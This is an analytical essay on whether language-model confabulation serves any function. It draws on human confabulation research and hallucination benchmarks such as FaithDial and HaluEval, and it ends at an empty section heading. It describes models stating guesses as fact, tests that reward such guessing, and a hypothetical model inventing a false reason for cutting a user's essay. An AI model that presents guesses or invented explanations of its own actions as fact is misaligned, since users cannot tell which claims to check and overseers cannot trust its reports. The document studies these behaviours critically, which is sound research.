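# Is some model confabulation functional, and what does suppressing it cost?

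## What confabulation means in people and in language models

To confabulate is to fill a gap in one's knowledge with a plausible but ungrounded statement, without intending to deceive and without signalling that it is a guess. Doctors first used the word for patients with damaged memories. It is now also applied to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which often fill gaps in a similar way. In a small test in May 2025, reported in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for the birthday of the paper's first author, the OpenAI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai. They asked for a day and month only "if you know". In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

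More elaborate questions had the same result. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and all three were wrong, though in the right field. Researchers call such output "hallucination", a broader term for anything plausible that is false or unsupported.

### How a model comes to answer at all

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its internal settings until it predicts well how the text in an enormous collection continues. The model learns facts that recur often, such as Einstein's birthday. It cannot work out from any pattern a birthday that appears once or never, but it easily learns that a date follows "his birthday is". In post-training, developers use examples or rewards to shape how the model answers. The model could learn at this stage to leave a question unanswered when it does not know the answer.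 Kalai and colleagues argue that it mostly does not learn this, because the usual tests reward guessing over leaving an answer blank.

A model abstains when it lacks the knowledge to answer a question and so declines to answer or says that the answer is not known. Refusing to help with something dangerous is not abstention in this sense. The share of questions a model does answer is its coverage, and the share of those answers that are wrong is its risk. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the paper, gives figures for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. Coverage therefore fell from 99% to 48%, and risk fell from about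 76% to about 54%.

The older model's accuracy is two points higher. Some of that gap may come from over-abstention, where the newer model declined questions it would have answered correctly. These figures can't show whether it does, because they come from two different models. A fair measurement would compare one model before and after it learned to abstain.

Calibration is a separate property that people easily confuse with honesty. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days with a 70% forecast. Pretrained models are often well calibrated, and GPT-4 was better calibrated on multiple-choice questions before its reinforcement learning (training by reward) than after it. But a model's probabilities can be well calibrated even when its text expresses no uncertainty. A model with no information about Kalai's birthday might give each date of the year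 the same 1-in-365 chance, then print one date with no sign of doubt.

### The clinical word and its everyday use

Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, a patient whose memory is impaired by damage to the frontal part of the brain. Henry correctly reports that he has a wife and four children, but says he has been married for four months, when it has been thirty years. When asked how he could have four children after four months, he says they are adopted, which is also false. Clinicians call the claim about four months a primary confabulation and the claim about adoption, which defends it, a secondary one. Henry is sincere throughout. According to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (2017), a clinical trial, such patients feel strongly that they are right, resist correction and act on what they have made up.

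*Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* (2020) distinguishes provoked confabulations, which answer a direct question, from spontaneous ones. A chatbot's inventions mostly resemble the provoked kind, since it writes in reply to a prompt. A chatbot can also produce something like Henry's second answer. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) describe models' tendency to elaborate on a false premise so that the text stays coherent.

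In the everyday sense, confabulation doesn't require brain damage. Bortolotti quotes a definition by the psychologists Max Coltheart and Martha Turner, in which a person confabulates when they lack access to the answer to a question but give one anyway, instead of saying "I don't know", and don't mean to deceive. For example, a company director says she hired a man over a woman because he had more relevant experience, when the two had equal experience and a bias she can't detect in herself led her to choose him. She doesn't know the real cause and gives a plausible one instead, without intending to lie.

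Under that definition, a confabulated answer can be true. Older definitions required it to be false, but Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, argues that they were mistaken, because the same process can produce a true answer by luck. For example, psychologists have led people to "remember" getting lost in a shopping mall as children. If one of those people really had been lost there, but the memory still came from the experimenter's suggestion, it would be a true confabulation. Bortolotti also prefers to define confabulation by lack of grounding rather than falsehood.

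A test that checks only whether answers are right will count a model's lucky inventions as knowledge. This effect is tiny for questions about birthdays, because a guessed date is rarely right. But blind guessing gets yes-or-no questions right half the time, so an error rate could miss half of the confabulation.

### The argument over the word

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and a language model has no senses. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, therefore prefer "confabulation", though they concede that fewer people know the word. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, add that confabulation carries less stigma and that healthy people do it too. A philosopher who writes online as hilariusbookbinder, in *Hallucination, bullshit, confabulation*, also prefers the term to "bullshit", which the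 philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as talk indifferent to the truth. On this view, model errors are too orderly to be bullshit, because models connect real pieces of information and fill the gaps between them.

In Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting* (2023), the biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu argue that "bullshit" is the right word because both medical terms imply a malfunction. In their view, a model that puts the population of Mars at 2.5 billion is working as designed, producing plausible replies and guessing when it lacks data.

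Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three words. They argue that researchers have never agreed what "confabulation" means in people, and that if it means false memory of one's own past, chatbots have no personal past to misremember. They add that people seem to confabulate largely to make sense of themselves and their experiences, mostly without noticing, and that there is no evidence that chatbots do anything similar.

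The objection about memory can be answered. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) apply the word "confabulation" to models because of similarities in observable behaviour, namely gap-filling and coherence, and they accept that the mechanisms differ fundamentally. Coltheart and Turner's definition can also be read as describing behaviour. The objection about purpose is harder to answer, because using the same word for people and models is no evidence that confabulation does for models whatever good it does for people.

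Some definitions of confabulation include its benefit, which seems a poor starting point for finding out whether it is useful. Bortolotti and Cox (2009), in *'Faultless' ignorance*, want an account of human confabulation to acknowledge its possible advantages, and Sui and colleagues define confabulation in language models as a narrative impulse similar to human storytelling.

Technical papers have given "confabulation" narrower meanings that conflict. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that initializes the program's random choices). For example, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the right target for the drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. Kim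 and colleagues would not call that a confabulation. They use the word only when the model never gives the right answer or admits doubt under any rewording, instruction or sampling setting they try. They call an error that sometimes gives way to the right answer a "semantic illusion". Kalai's three birthdays meet the first definition, but whether they meet the second depends on what the model would have written under other phrasings.

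Researchers agree more about errors copied from bad training data. Farquhar and colleagues separate these from confabulation, and de Boer and colleagues call a model that repeats them misinformed, because it has a source, but an unreliable one.

### Guesses, hypotheses and fiction

Whether a date given on thin evidence is a confabulation depends on how the reader, or the next step in the process, is meant to take it. Suppose "15-06" appears in four replies, with equally thin evidence each time. If the user asked for the date only "if you know", the bare answer "15-06" is a confabulation, because giving any date implies knowing it. If the reply says "I'm not sure, but perhaps 15-06", the date is a marked guess. In a program that checks possible dates against a public register, it is a hypothesis that the check may reject. As the birthday of a character in a novel, it is fiction that the user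 requested.

Bortolotti distinguishes confabulation in people from both fiction and lying. A confabulated story has no better support than a fairy tale, but the teller offers it as true, and a teller who knew better would be lying. Kalai and colleagues also separate fiction from confident falsehoods, and they don't object to a language model making things up when a user requests fiction. The prompt can also make clear that an answer is a guess. They suggest that a test meant to elicit guesses should include the instruction "Make your best guess even if you are unsure". A model that then gives a date without any caveat isn't misleading anyone, because the instruction asked for a guess.

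Kim and colleagues group marked guesses and abstentions together as "expressed uncertainty", since both warn the reader. But the two differ in what the user loses when a model stops confabulating. If the model replaces "15 June" with "perhaps June, but I have no record of it", the user loses only some false confidence. If it writes "I don't know" instead, the user also loses the guess, and some guesses are good. The effect of training confabulation away therefore depends a great deal on what replaces it.

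Much of the published evidence blurs these categories. Kim and colleagues audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, and found that only 35% defined the term as confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 reported having done so.

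Arguments in favour of hallucination can conflate different kinds of output in the same way. Sui and colleagues list protein discovery and inspiration for creative writing among the uses where it might be valuable. But a protein design that a laboratory goes on to test is a hypothesis, and a plot idea that a novelist asked for is fiction, so their value is little evidence that stating a false birthday as fact is useful.

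### What "functional" can mean

People who call confabulation functional may mean that training rewards it, that it does some good, or that it comes with an ability worth having.

The claim about reward has the strongest support. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that next-word prediction and accuracy-based tests both encourage unwarranted guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank, a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. A model tuned to such tests does best if it always names a date. A biologist might call that a function, since the habit persists because of its effects. But the guess doesn't help a person who wants to know the birthday, because it is almost certainly wrong, so the reward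 doesn't show that guessing is beneficial. It also gives no reason to expect that suppressing confabulation would lose anything except points on tests that reward unwarranted guessing.

Confabulation is beneficial if it improves outcomes for the user, the task or the model's own later work. Suppose a coding agent, a model that carries out tasks through software tools, needs a settings file and nobody has told it where the file is. It writes that the file is in the usual folder, continues, and turns out to be right. If it had stopped to ask, the user would have lost an afternoon. If that happens often enough, training the habit away would make the agent less useful. But the agent could have saved the same afternoon by writing that it would assume the usual folder and check. To show that confabulation is beneficial, one therefore has to show that stating a guess as fact works better than labeling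 it as a guess, as well as better than stopping to ask. Bortolotti argues something similar about people, whose ill-grounded explanations may support their sense of competence better than admitting ignorance would.

The by-product claim can be true even if every confabulation is worthless. Michaelian describes a similar dispute about human memory. Theorists who see memory as an archive have to treat its errors as malfunctions. On the rival simulation theory, remembering draws on the same constructive ability as imagining the future, so a memory system that is working properly can still construct a past event that never happened. Similarly, a language model might use the same ability to give a fictional character a fitting birthday and to give Kalai a false one. If suppressing confabulation damaged that shared ability, the model might refuse to name the character's birthday or give every character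 the same one. The loss may be small or nil if training can teach the model to treat the two requests differently. Sui and colleagues suggest that confabulation may be closely tied to a capacity for coherent narrative, but an association in finished text doesn't show that one depends on the other. Testing for dependence would require measuring a model's storytelling and its errors separately, before and after the training.

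## What confabulation does for people, and whether the reasons carry over to models

The best-known confabulations in people come from a few patients with severe epilepsy. To limit their seizures, surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Each hemisphere receives the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left can produce speech. If an experimenter flashes a picture to one side for a quarter of a second, too briefly for the eyes to move, only one hemisphere receives the image.

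Marinsek, Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, describe a classic experiment in which a patient's left hemisphere received a picture of a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a picture of a snow scene. He then pointed to cards that went with what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel, which goes with snow, but the speaking half of his brain had no information about the snow. Asked about his choices, he said it was simple: the claw went with the chicken, and "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed". *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* points out that he told this story instead of answering "I don't know".

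Another experiment involved a patient known as PS, who could read with his right hemisphere but speak only with his left. When experimenters showed his right hemisphere the command "stand up", he stood, and when they asked him why, he said he had needed to stretch. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) recounts that researchers explained such replies using the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find a mismatch between what they expect and what happens stressful and try to reduce it. A man who finds himself standing without having decided to stand faces such a mismatch, and a story about stretching removes it. Researchers also proposed that such stories help people keep a sense of having one mind. The experiments show that patients produce these stories easily and sound confident, but not that they were better off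 than if they had admitted ignorance.

Marinsek and colleagues suggest another purpose for filling gaps. In their account, the left hemisphere mostly produces explanations, while the right mostly checks them and rejects the implausible ones. After split-brain patients studied scenes on a common theme, their left hemispheres falsely recognized new scenes that fitted the theme, but their right hemispheres did not. Some patients paralysed by right-hemisphere damage still overrated what they could do with the paralysed limb, even just after failing to do it. One woman believed her left arm was her mother's. After researchers ran cold water into her left ear, which briefly raises activity in the right hemisphere, she recognized the arm as her own for up to two hours.

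Some findings don't fit such a neat division, and Marinsek and colleagues use "hemisphere" as shorthand for many local processes. If they are broadly right, though, the useful thing is the ability to produce hypotheses in a brain that can also reject them. A confabulation would then be a hypothesis that the brain failed to reject, or had no information to reject.

### Invented reasons for ordinary choices

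Healthy people also explain their choices with reasons that can't be right. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti builds her argument around a 1977 study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson. In what looked like a consumer survey, some participants chose among four different nightgowns and others among four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They tended to prefer the item furthest to the right. When asked why, they cited softness or colour, even for the identical stockings, and never mentioned position.

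Bortolotti acknowledges that the study can be interpreted in other ways. The right-hand pair may have looked brighter to some people because of its position, in which case they reported their true reason and were wrong only about the stockings. Others may have taken "why?" as a request to justify their choice rather than to explain what caused it. Some psychologists doubt that position affected the choices.

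A later method avoids part of this problem by asking people to explain choices they never made. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes the original version, from 2005. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces, chose the more attractive face in each pair and explained their choice. On some trials the experimenter secretly switched the photographs, so participants were looking at the face they had rejected. They reported the switch on only 13% of those trials, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, and on most of the others they gave reasons for preferring the rejected face. That study also presents evidence from pupil measurements and behaviour that people covertly detect switches, so a participant who says nothing hasn't necessarily missed the change.

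An invented reason can affect what people think afterwards. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) gave people false information about their own earlier answers on political issues. According to 1cademy's study notes, *False Beliefs and Confabulation’s Lasting Effects on Political Attitudes*, participants accepted the false answers as their own about half the time, and the false answers still influenced their attitudes a week later. Attitudes changed more when people had to argue for the false answer than when they only had to acknowledge it, but longer arguments didn't go with larger changes. Strandberg (2020), in *The malleability of political attitudes*, also identifies confabulated reasoning as an important part of the process.

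These results cast doubt on the idea that confabulation keeps people true to themselves, because the participants became more consistent with an opinion that an experimenter had planted.

The effect also has limits. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked on a ten-point scale, then asked them to explain some of the ratings, three of which had been shifted by three points. Participants missed nearly 41% of the changes. But when the researchers revealed that they had altered some ratings and asked for the original ones, participants gave the altered rating in only 3% of cases. The two results don't contradict each other, because this experiment tested memory after a warning and Strandberg and colleagues tested opinions. They suggest that people can often drop a confabulation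 once they have reason to doubt it.

### Distorted memories in dementia

The case that confabulation benefits people looks strongest when memory loss is permanent. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2018), in *The epistemic innocence of clinical memory distortions*, discuss Martha, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who often told the story of how she had learned to drive and bought her own car despite the doubts of her husband and family. She sometimes repeated it within one conversation, and her versions didn't always agree. But the story preserved her belief that she was someone who followed her own mind.

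Another of their cases, RM, confabulated after a brain injury from a car accident. His school soccer team had once named him player of the year, and he said this had happened four or five years in a row. The number was wrong, but the story preserved the fact that he had been a good player.

Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett compare having a distorted memory with having no memory to report, because an accurate one is often unavailable. They see two benefits in the distorted memory. Someone with a story to tell can keep talking to other people, who may respond to it or correct it, and conversation itself seems to help thinking and memory. Telling the story also helps the person retain the true beliefs it contains. In one study they cite, people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's gave fewer and vaguer answers about who they were, and this was associated with the loss of memories of their own lives.

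Most of this evidence is correlational. For example, people with advanced dementia report greater well-being than people with mild memory loss. One hypothesis is that they remember fewer facts that would contradict a flattering picture of themselves, but advanced dementia changes much else that could affect how they feel. People also disagree about whether carers should contradict false statements by people with Alzheimer's. A method of care called SPECAL advises against it, but the Alzheimer's Society, a British charity, has objected to the method as "systematic deception".

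### Bortolotti's argument

Everyday confabulation is harder to defend, because healthy people could in principle learn the truth. Bortolotti's defence of it runs roughly as follows.

1. Introspection often doesn't reveal the real causes of people's choices, and people don't realize that it doesn't.
2. When someone asks for a reason, they therefore give a plausible one, sincerely, instead of saying "I don't know".
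3. The reason supports their sense of being competent people who choose for good reasons, and fits the choice into a stable set of values.
4. People who see themselves this way persist longer and plan better, including when they are trying to find something out.
5. Once they have stated a reason, other people can question it, which may lead them to correct it.

Bortolotti distinguishes several ways the true explanation can be unavailable to someone. A shopper may never have heard of position effects. A manager may learn about unconscious bias at a training workshop but refuse to apply it to herself because she thinks of herself as fair. Another shopper may know about position effects but dismiss them as too silly to explain a purchase.

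Separate evidence supports the link between competence and success. Bortolotti cites a study of graduates looking for work, in which those who played down the inconsistency of their preferences felt better about their prospects and were more likely to get desirable offers. She also cites research in which people with inflated views of themselves were more productive and resilient. But these studies concern self-confidence and consistency in general, so it is an inference that a made-up reason for choosing stockings adds noticeably to either.

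Confabulation can also lead to further false beliefs, which Bortolotti counts as a serious drawback but not an inevitable one. A shopper who says she chose a pair of stockings for its softness now believes that one of four identical pairs is softer. A manager who invents a reason for rejecting a candidate may come to believe that the candidate had less experience. But if a woman picks a nightgown because it is on the right, says she picked it because it was the softest, and it really is the softest, she is wrong about her reason but has formed no false belief about the nightgowns. Bortolotti doesn't claim that the benefits of confabulation cancel out its drawbacks.

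She also considers whether "I don't know" would invite more help than a made-up answer, and replies that it depends on how listeners interpret it. If they hear "there is a reason, but I haven't found it", admitting ignorance encourages discussion at least as well as confabulating does. If they hear "I chose at random", the conversation may end there. Either way, the admission doesn't make the speaker feel like a competent decision-maker. So on her account, people can get feedback without confabulating, and only the boost to their self-image requires an invented reason.

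Murray and Finocchiaro, in *These Confabulations Are Guaranteed to Improve Your Marriage!*, agree that confabulation is useful but doubt part of the evidence that unconscious influences shape behaviour, because reviews that pool many studies have found only small or narrow effects. They argue that confabulation mainly helps people work together. Someone who grabs one of several identical boxes of pasta has no reason for choosing that one, but giving a reason makes them seem predictable, and people cooperate more easily with predictable partners.

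Confabulation may also help people keep long commitments. Murray and Finocchiaro put the chance of divorce at 40% to 60%, depending on the group. When researchers asked people to estimate the chance for their own marriages, the average answer was 22.6% and the most common was zero. Murray and Finocchiaro suggest that such optimism helps couples get through bad periods. It might, but couples could also be optimistic because they are already happy.

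### Epistemic innocence and its limits

Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett call a belief "epistemically innocent" when it is flawed but does something for a person's knowledge that nothing better could do. They borrow the idea from criminal law, where self-defence can justify an act that would otherwise be an offence, and duress can excuse one. For a distorted memory, they set two conditions:

- **Epistemic benefit:** the memory gives the person a significant benefit in knowing or learning things, such as preventing a serious loss of knowledge.
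- **No alternatives:** the person has no access to a less distorted memory that would give the same benefit.

The woman who tells the story of her car plausibly meets both conditions, because the story preserves knowledge about herself and she can't retrieve a more accurate version. Meeting the conditions doesn't make a belief justified, and the belief may still do more harm than good. For example, listeners who notice the errors may stop trusting her, and she may then withdraw from company. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett accept this, but reply that saying nothing can also isolate her.

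They also consider whether therapy could provide the same benefits with fewer drawbacks. They know of no such treatment for dementia, but say that if one appeared, it would matter in judging whether the distorted memory was innocent.

Everyday confabulators less clearly meet the second condition. Murray and Finocchiaro describe research in which people rated their partner's looks higher than others did, but could accurately report how attractive others found the partner. They could therefore access the more realistic view when asked the right question. Murray and Finocchiaro call this willful ignorance, in which people fail to consult what they know because it threatens something they care about. That may be useful, but these people did have something better to consult.

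The philosopher Elly Vintiadis questions the first condition with the case of a woman whose partner abuses her. The woman says that he didn't mean to push her, or that all couples fight. In *Confabulation: good, bad, or inevitable?*, a blog post replying to Vintiadis, Bortolotti grants that the story has the features she associates with innocence: it helps the woman feel less helpless, and telling it gives others a chance to challenge it. Vintiadis objects that nobody is likely to challenge it where people regard domestic violence as normal. The woman then goes on believing a story that hides the abuse from her.

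Bortolotti replies that innocence is only a potential, and that whether a given belief fulfils it depends on the person's state of mind, the evidence they have and the people around them. She argues that some irrational beliefs could help, without claiming that any particular one does. This answers the objection, but if the benefit depends so heavily on circumstances, anyone who claims it for a new kind of case has to show that the circumstances are right.

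### When an invented reason becomes a rule

A false account of past behaviour can also change future behaviour. *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality* (Jefferson, 2018) takes an example from the philosopher Jesse Summers. A man gives money to a beggar because he is afraid of him, but explains to himself that it is good to help people in need. He then meets another beggar. If he wants to see himself as consistent, he now feels some pressure to give again, or at least to find a relevant difference between the two cases. The false explanation for his first gift may therefore actually motivate a second.

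Jefferson supports this with evidence that people try to live up to descriptions of themselves. In one study, children became tidier when told that they were tidy than when told that tidiness mattered. Other people supplied that description, so the study supports the idea that self-image affects behavior but doesn't test whether invented reasons do.

The same pull can make people worse. In Jefferson's example, a woman walks past a beggar in the freezing rain and then sees her friend stop and give him money. She tells herself that beggars only spend money on drugs, though she really walked past because it was cold and she didn't want to get out her wallet. Once she has adopted that principle, she will find it easier to refuse next time. Jefferson concludes that what matters is whether the principle is good, not whether it accurately describes her original motive.

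Jefferson adds that an honest explanation can be discouraging. Someone who admits "I didn't stand up to the bully because I'm a coward" may expect to be a coward next time, and a kinder but false explanation might make them braver. But resolving to stand up next time could have the same effect without misrepresenting what happened.

### Whether the argument applies to language models

Most of this literature is about people explaining their own behaviour, whereas most chatbot confabulations are false claims about other things, such as the three wrong dates DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai's birthday. Models' fabricated explanations of their own reasoning are a closer match, but each part of the human argument still needs to be checked separately for them.

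According to Bortolotti, people confabulate because they don't realize that the answer is unavailable to them. A model can also lack the answer, but there are often signs that it does. A well-calibrated model may assign a low probability to the date it gives, and someone who asks the same question several times and gets different dates can infer that the model is guessing. In such cases, the system contains information about its own uncertainty that doesn't appear in its answer.

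The most distinctive benefit of confabulation in Bortolotti's account depends on having a self-image to protect. There is no good evidence that a chatbot feels incompetent after writing "I don't know", or that it withdraws from conversation to avoid embarrassment, so there is no good reason to think this benefit carries over to models. Confabulation might still help a model persist at a task, even without the psychology. A coding agent's earlier text becomes part of the input for its next step, so the agent might give up sooner after writing "I don't know why this test fails" than after writing a confident but baseless diagnosis.

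Researchers could test this by stopping an agent halfway through a set of tasks and continuing each task from three versions of its notes: one with the confident diagnosis, one with the same diagnosis marked as a guess, and one with the cause marked as unknown. If the agent finished more tasks with the confident version than with the marked guess, confabulation would have something like the benefit in models that it has in people. That benefit would still have to outweigh the damage done when an agent acts on a false diagnosis of its own failure.

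**Coherence and memory.** Henry, the patient with the four-month marriage, kept his story consistent by inventing an adoption. A chatbot that elaborates on a false premise also produces a consistent story, but it leaves the reader with two falsehoods instead of one. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett point to an offsetting benefit for people with dementia, since repeating a story may help them keep a true belief they would otherwise lose. That benefit doesn't usually carry over to models. A model's internal settings stay the same while it answers, so it loses no information if it doesn't make up a story.

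Jefferson's mechanism, in which a confabulated reason shapes later conduct, has a better chance of carrying over to models. Suppose a model cuts a paragraph from a user's essay and, when asked why, says it was keeping the essay under 500 words, although nobody had mentioned a limit. Because that explanation stays in the conversation, the model may keep to 500 words in later edits. It would then behave more predictably, as Murray and Finocchiaro say people do. As in Jefferson's cases, this helps the user only if the rule is a good one. But the user could get the same consistency without the false explanation, by asking for a 500-word limit or having the model propose one openly.

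**The availability of "I don't know".** The argument from innocence is weakest here, because models such as gpt-5-thinking-mini can say "I don't know", and a model can often give a guess marked as a guess. If training has left a particular model unable to tell a guess from a memory, it might still be in something like the patient's position. But Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett allow that an effective treatment would change their verdict on a patient, and developers can retrain a model. Pointing out that tests reward guessing doesn't help the argument either. A model trained that way resembles the manager who can't accept that she is biased, except that developers choose the rewards and can change them.

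Training a model to abstain counts as an alternative under this condition only if it gives the same benefit, and a model trained that way might also withhold correct answers or become worse at other things. If those losses were large and no other training avoided them, a tendency to confabulate could be an unavoidable side effect of something useful. We can only find out how large the losses are by measuring them.

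In the dementia cases, the person who confabulates gets most of the benefit, and the listener is often a relative or carer who knows the facts. A chatbot's user has usually asked because they don't know the answer. They suffer the consequences if it is wrong, and they are poorly placed to supply the correction that Bortolotti hopes for, like the people around Vintiadis's abused woman, who hear the story and see nothing to challenge. A confident tone makes this worse because the user can't tell from it which claims to check.

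Feedback is more reliable when a program tests the model's code or checks its answer against a register. But the program will catch a wrong answer just as well if the model marks it as a guess. A correction may help only within the same conversation, unless the system stores it or developers later train on it.

One version of the human argument is that a useful mechanism can produce errors that are not useful themselves. This version doesn't depend on a person having a self-image or a helpful listener. *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs* (Puddifoot and Bortolotti, 2018) discusses an experiment in which people study a list of words such as "baker", "butter", "dough" and "flour". Many later remember seeing "bread", which wasn't on the list. In one version with six lists, participants falsely recalled such words 40% of the time, about as often as they correctly recalled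 words from the middle of a list.

Puddifoot and Bortolotti argue that the benefit comes from the processes that produced the error, not from falsely remembering "bread" itself. One possible explanation for the error is that related ideas bring each other to mind, which also helps people predict what they will find in an unfamiliar office. Another is that people remember the gist of a list for longer than its details. Someone who leaves a shopping list at work may wrongly remember that it included sugar, but still know that her partner is planning to bake a cake. Puddifoot and Bortolotti therefore extend the idea of innocence from beliefs to the mechanisms that produce them.

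This is the part of the human case most likely to apply to language models, which also learn what tends to go with what and use it to complete things they have never seen. It supports the by-product claim, that confabulation comes with a useful ability, but it doesn't show that the ability requires the errors. The human evidence gives some reason to think it doesn't. Participants in the face-rating experiment abandoned nearly all the altered ratings after a warning, and nothing suggests that they lost their ability to make inferences. If Marinsek and colleagues are right, the brain can reduce the errors and keep the ability because it checks hypotheses as well as producing them. The corresponding approach for a model would be to change which possibilities it states as fact without reducing its ability to generate them. Training that reduced that ability would be more likely to take away something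 useful.

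## What models write when they fill gaps

In their 2024 defence of confabulation, Sui and colleagues compared fabricated and truthful replies in three collections of dialogue and found that the fabricated ones read more like stories. They inferred that a model's tendency to confabulate may be closely associated with a valuable ability, because people use stories to make sense of things and to communicate.

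### How story-like fabricated replies are

To measure "narrativity", Sui and colleagues trained a classifier on Reddit posts that experts had labelled as stories or non-stories. For any new text, it gives a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the text is a story. The average scores were:

| Dataset | Hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.518 |
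| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.612 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | (no such label) | 0.638 |

In FaithDial and BEGIN, hallucinated replies score about half a standard deviation higher than truthful ones on how story-like they are, a moderate difference. In HaluEval the difference is about a tenth of a standard deviation, and it disappears among the most story-like replies. The cutoff for the top quarter of each group there is 0.768 for truthful replies and 0.759 for hallucinated ones.

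Sui and colleagues also found, across 43,842 replies, that narrativity predicted whether a reply was labelled a hallucination. The result is statistically significant, but even a very weak relationship can be significant in a sample that large. According to their equation, raising a reply's narrativity score from 0.52 to 0.62, roughly the gap between the FaithDial averages, raises its chance of being labelled a hallucination from about 67% to 68%.

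### Who wrote the fabricated replies

People wrote the "hallucinated" replies in *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022). The dataset started from conversations in which one person asked about a topic and another answered with the help of a sentence from Wikipedia. In one conversation, the first person says they would love to learn to surf but are terrified of sharks, and asks, "Do you surf?" The second, given a definition of surfing, replies that they absolutely love to surf. The dataset labels this reply a partial hallucination because the definition doesn't support it, but the writer may well love surfing.

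Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, explain that such labels count a reply as hallucinated if the supplied text doesn't support it, even if it is true. They analysed a sample of the same conversations and found that 50.9% of the hallucinations disclosed opinions, feelings or personal experiences. A classifier trained on Reddit stories will probably give high scores to people talking about their own lives. The difference in FaithDial may therefore show mainly that personal anecdotes are more story-like than encyclopedia facts.

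BEGIN comes from that second study and mixes human replies with replies from three older models trained on human conversations. Developers designed one of these models, CTRL, to stay close to the supplied text. In the Wikipedia conversations, 42% of CTRL's replies were accurate but uncooperative, and most of those copied large chunks of the source without fitting them to the conversation. Sui and colleagues count such replies as truthful. Encyclopedia text pasted into a chat is unlikely to read like a story, so it probably lowers the average for truthful replies.

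A model did write the fabricated replies in *HaluEval*, but on request. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) showed ChatGPT a conversation, the relevant facts and the correct reply, then told it to write a plausible but false one. In 8,330 of the 10,000 dialogue examples, the method was to replace a name with a similar one. For instance, one false reply named Steven Spielberg instead of Christopher Nolan as the director of *The Dark Knight*. ChatGPT had the right answer and was told to get it wrong, so this isn't confabulation. Changing a name leaves most of the sentence as it was, which may be why the two averages are so close.

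HaluEval also contains more suitable material, which Sui and colleagues left out because they wanted to compare only dialogues. Li and colleagues collected ChatGPT's answers to 5,000 ordinary requests, chosen because its answers to them varied most, and human labellers found hallucinations in 977. Without being asked to invent anything, ChatGPT answered a request for the oldest photo of a cat by describing an 1840 daguerreotype called "Cat with Blue Ribbon", which the labellers could not verify. Comparing such hallucinated answers with ChatGPT's accurate answers to similar requests would be a much better test of whether confabulations are unusually story-like.

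### What the truthful replies leave out

The truthful replies in FaithDial are also a poor sample of truthful replies in general. Sui and colleagues used the 21,445 replies that FaithDial's workers had edited. The workers were told to fix replies that were unsupported, generic (such as "That's nice") or uncooperative. They had no reason to edit a reply that was already accurate and helpful, so many of the best truthful replies never entered the sample. The sample did include bland and unhelpful replies, which Sui and colleagues counted as truthful. This probably lowers the truthful average, but the published figures don't show by how much.

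Sui and colleagues also compared the fabricated replies with their edited versions and found the edited versions less story-like. This comparison avoids the problem of generic replies, but the editors had deliberately removed personal anecdotes. In the edited surfing conversation, the speaker is a bot that can't surf and offers a fact about surfers instead. Such an edit should lower the narrativity score, whoever wrote the original.

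Editing the anecdotes out of the training conversations made a model's replies more engaging as well as more honest. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues trained one copy of a model called T5 on the original conversations and another on the edited ones. The share of replies that human raters judged hallucinated fell from 55.8% to 23.2%. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average score for cooperativeness rose from 2.97 to 3.63, and the average for engagement rose from 1.72 to 2.33.

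However, the raters gave these scores only to replies they had already judged faithful, so they never scored the model's invented anecdotes, which people may enjoy more. The benefit also didn't carry over to another dataset, TopicalChat, where the model trained on edited replies scored lower for both qualities than a model trained on TopicalChat itself.

### Whether coherence makes a fabrication valuable

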